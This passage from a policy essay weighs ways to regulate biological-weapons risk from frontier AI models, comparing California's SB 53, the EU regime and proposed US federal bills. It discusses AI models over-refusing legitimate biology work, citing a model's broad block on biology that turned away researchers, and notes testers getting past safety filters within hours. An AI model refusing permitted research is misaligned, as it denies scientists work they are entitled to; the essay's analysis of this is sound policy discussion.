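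The effect on biosecurity of overriding SB 53 depends on whether Congress would replace it with something at least as strong. If Congress overrode SB 53 and enacted the House draft's audits, coverage and detection would probably improve. If it overrode SB 53 without replacing it, US developers would again have no frontier safety law to follow at home.

### Whether officials can write and run good rules

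Opponents of mandates can argue that if developers cannot tell from the available evidence whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, a regulator with less information will not do better, and the law may punish companies more or less at random.

But a legislature does not need a precise measurement to require a safeguard. The hypothetical safeguard that costs $200 million a year, and is worth $1 billion a year if the model is dangerous, is worth requiring whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%. A law could therefore require safeguards in cases of doubt, as Anthropic's old policy did. The objection is stronger against drastic measures. With these figures, a rule that cost $5 billion a year, perhaps by keeping a model off the market, would not be worth imposing even if the model were certainly dangerous.

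Rules can also go out of date. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Computing thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 may be matched in 2028 by one that took far fewer, which would fall outside California's law but be just as useful to an attacker.

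Legislators can deal with this by putting the duty in the statute and keeping the details outside it, where they are easier to change. The EU did so with its Code, and New York with its rulemaking powers. But officials can then weaken the details as easily as strengthen them, and a new administration might weaken them in its first week. It would be sensible to set the most important points in the statute, such as the duty to add safeguards in cases of doubt, and leave the test methods to regulators.

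A good law also needs people who can run it. Very few experts understand both frontier AI and biological weapons, and developers pay far more than governments. The Carnegie report's contributors are an example of how small the field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

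Governments can still build this kind of expertise, as Britain has done with AISI. The House draft would spread the work by licensing private auditors. The Washington Examiner reports that some in the industry have called its auditing regime "aggressive", which suggests they expect it to have some effect. But an auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient, so the government would need to check the auditors' work and withdraw licences from auditors who do it badly.

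The need for expertise raises the worry of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The leading developers have been unusually involved in drafting the rules. They have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers, and King & Spalding notes reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. Anthropic has also written a bill that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and developers could lobby one agency more easily than fifty state attorneys general.

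Large companies can also use complicated rules to keep out small ones. California mostly addresses this concern by exempting start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties. But the exemption also covers a small company with a very capable model, which is one of the cases that should worry a biosecurity official most. A better design might exempt small companies from paperwork but still require them to test for biological risk.

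Self-governance does not avoid capture either, because a company that writes its own framework and judges its own compliance has complete control over its regulator. The history of New York's bill also suggests that capture is more likely to make a law too weak than too strict.

### Useful biology and foreign models

A biosecurity mandate could do harm by making developers too cautious. If a company risks a large fine for helping an attacker but no penalty for refusing a vaccine researcher, it will refuse too many researchers. The harm would be serious, because any delay to work on vaccines, treatments and outbreak detection weakens defences against natural pandemics as well as attacks.

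This problem already exists without a mandate, however, as Claude Fable 5's broad block on biology showed. Each company currently decides for itself which scientists get fuller access, and a researcher it turns away has no right of appeal.

A well-designed law might help biologists by protecting developers from penalties when they give vetted laboratories access under agreed conditions, and by requiring developers to report how often they block legitimate work. GovAI's first priority is for companies to evaluate the biological risks of such trusted-access programmes. A regulator that saw figures for both missed threats and needless refusals could push companies to reduce both.

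A US statute cannot make a Chinese developer add filters to its models, and critics reasonably ask why American companies should bear costs that their rivals avoid. The EU's law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But withdrawing an open-weight model from that market would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

This is the hardest objection to answer, and the reply is only partial. The objection applies equally to voluntary precautions, so it gives no reason to prefer them. The most capable models still come from US companies, so a US rule would at least give governments some extra months. Filters also cost much less than a pause and do little to slow a company's research, so a US rule about biological safeguards should have little effect on the race with China.

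Other governments may also eventually want similar rules, since an engineered outbreak would not stay in one country. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the International Dialogue on AI Safety, meeting in London that April, urged states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate on DNA screening. It also notes that China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to cover AI safety. Neither step requires Chinese developers to test their models for biological uplift.

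### A comparison on the five tests

The ratings below are judgements about how each arrangement stood in early December 2026. The column for Warner's bill rates the September version as if Congress had passed it.

| Test | 2025 declarations | SB 53 | EU regime | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fair: the developers tested before release and acted on doubt, but outsiders could rarely check a finding of safety | Fair: companies must publish summaries of their results, but nobody routinely verifies them | Good on paper: the AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, though it has few staff | Good on paper: officials would have 45 days with a model before release, if they had people to test it |
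| Protection | Fair: filters stopped much of the misuse they targeted, but skilled testers got past them within hours | Weak: companies must describe and follow their own safeguards, with no legal minimum | Fair: companies must reduce the risk, but so far they decide how much is acceptable | Uncertain: a board would set enforceable standards that nobody has written yet |
| Persistence | Fair: the filters have stayed on, but Anthropic withdrew some of the promises behind them | Weak: companies can rewrite their frameworks, and Congress may override the law | Good: a developer cannot withdraw from Article 55, though officials can revise the Code | Fairly good: only Congress could repeal the duty, but the board could loosen its standards |
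| Coverage | Poor: three developers made declarations, and many others with capable models made none | Fair: it binds large developers whether or not they volunteer, but misses small companies and most biological models | Fairly good: it reaches foreign and open-weight developers, but may miss specialised biological models | Fair: it would bind developers that sell in the United States, but could not stop downloads of foreign models |
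| Consequence | None: nobody could penalise a developer that declined | Weak: fines stop at $1 million per violation, and the state cannot block a release | Good on paper: the Commission can impose large fines and recall a model, but has done neither | Fair: daily fines would add up, but a rich developer might find it cheaper to pay them |
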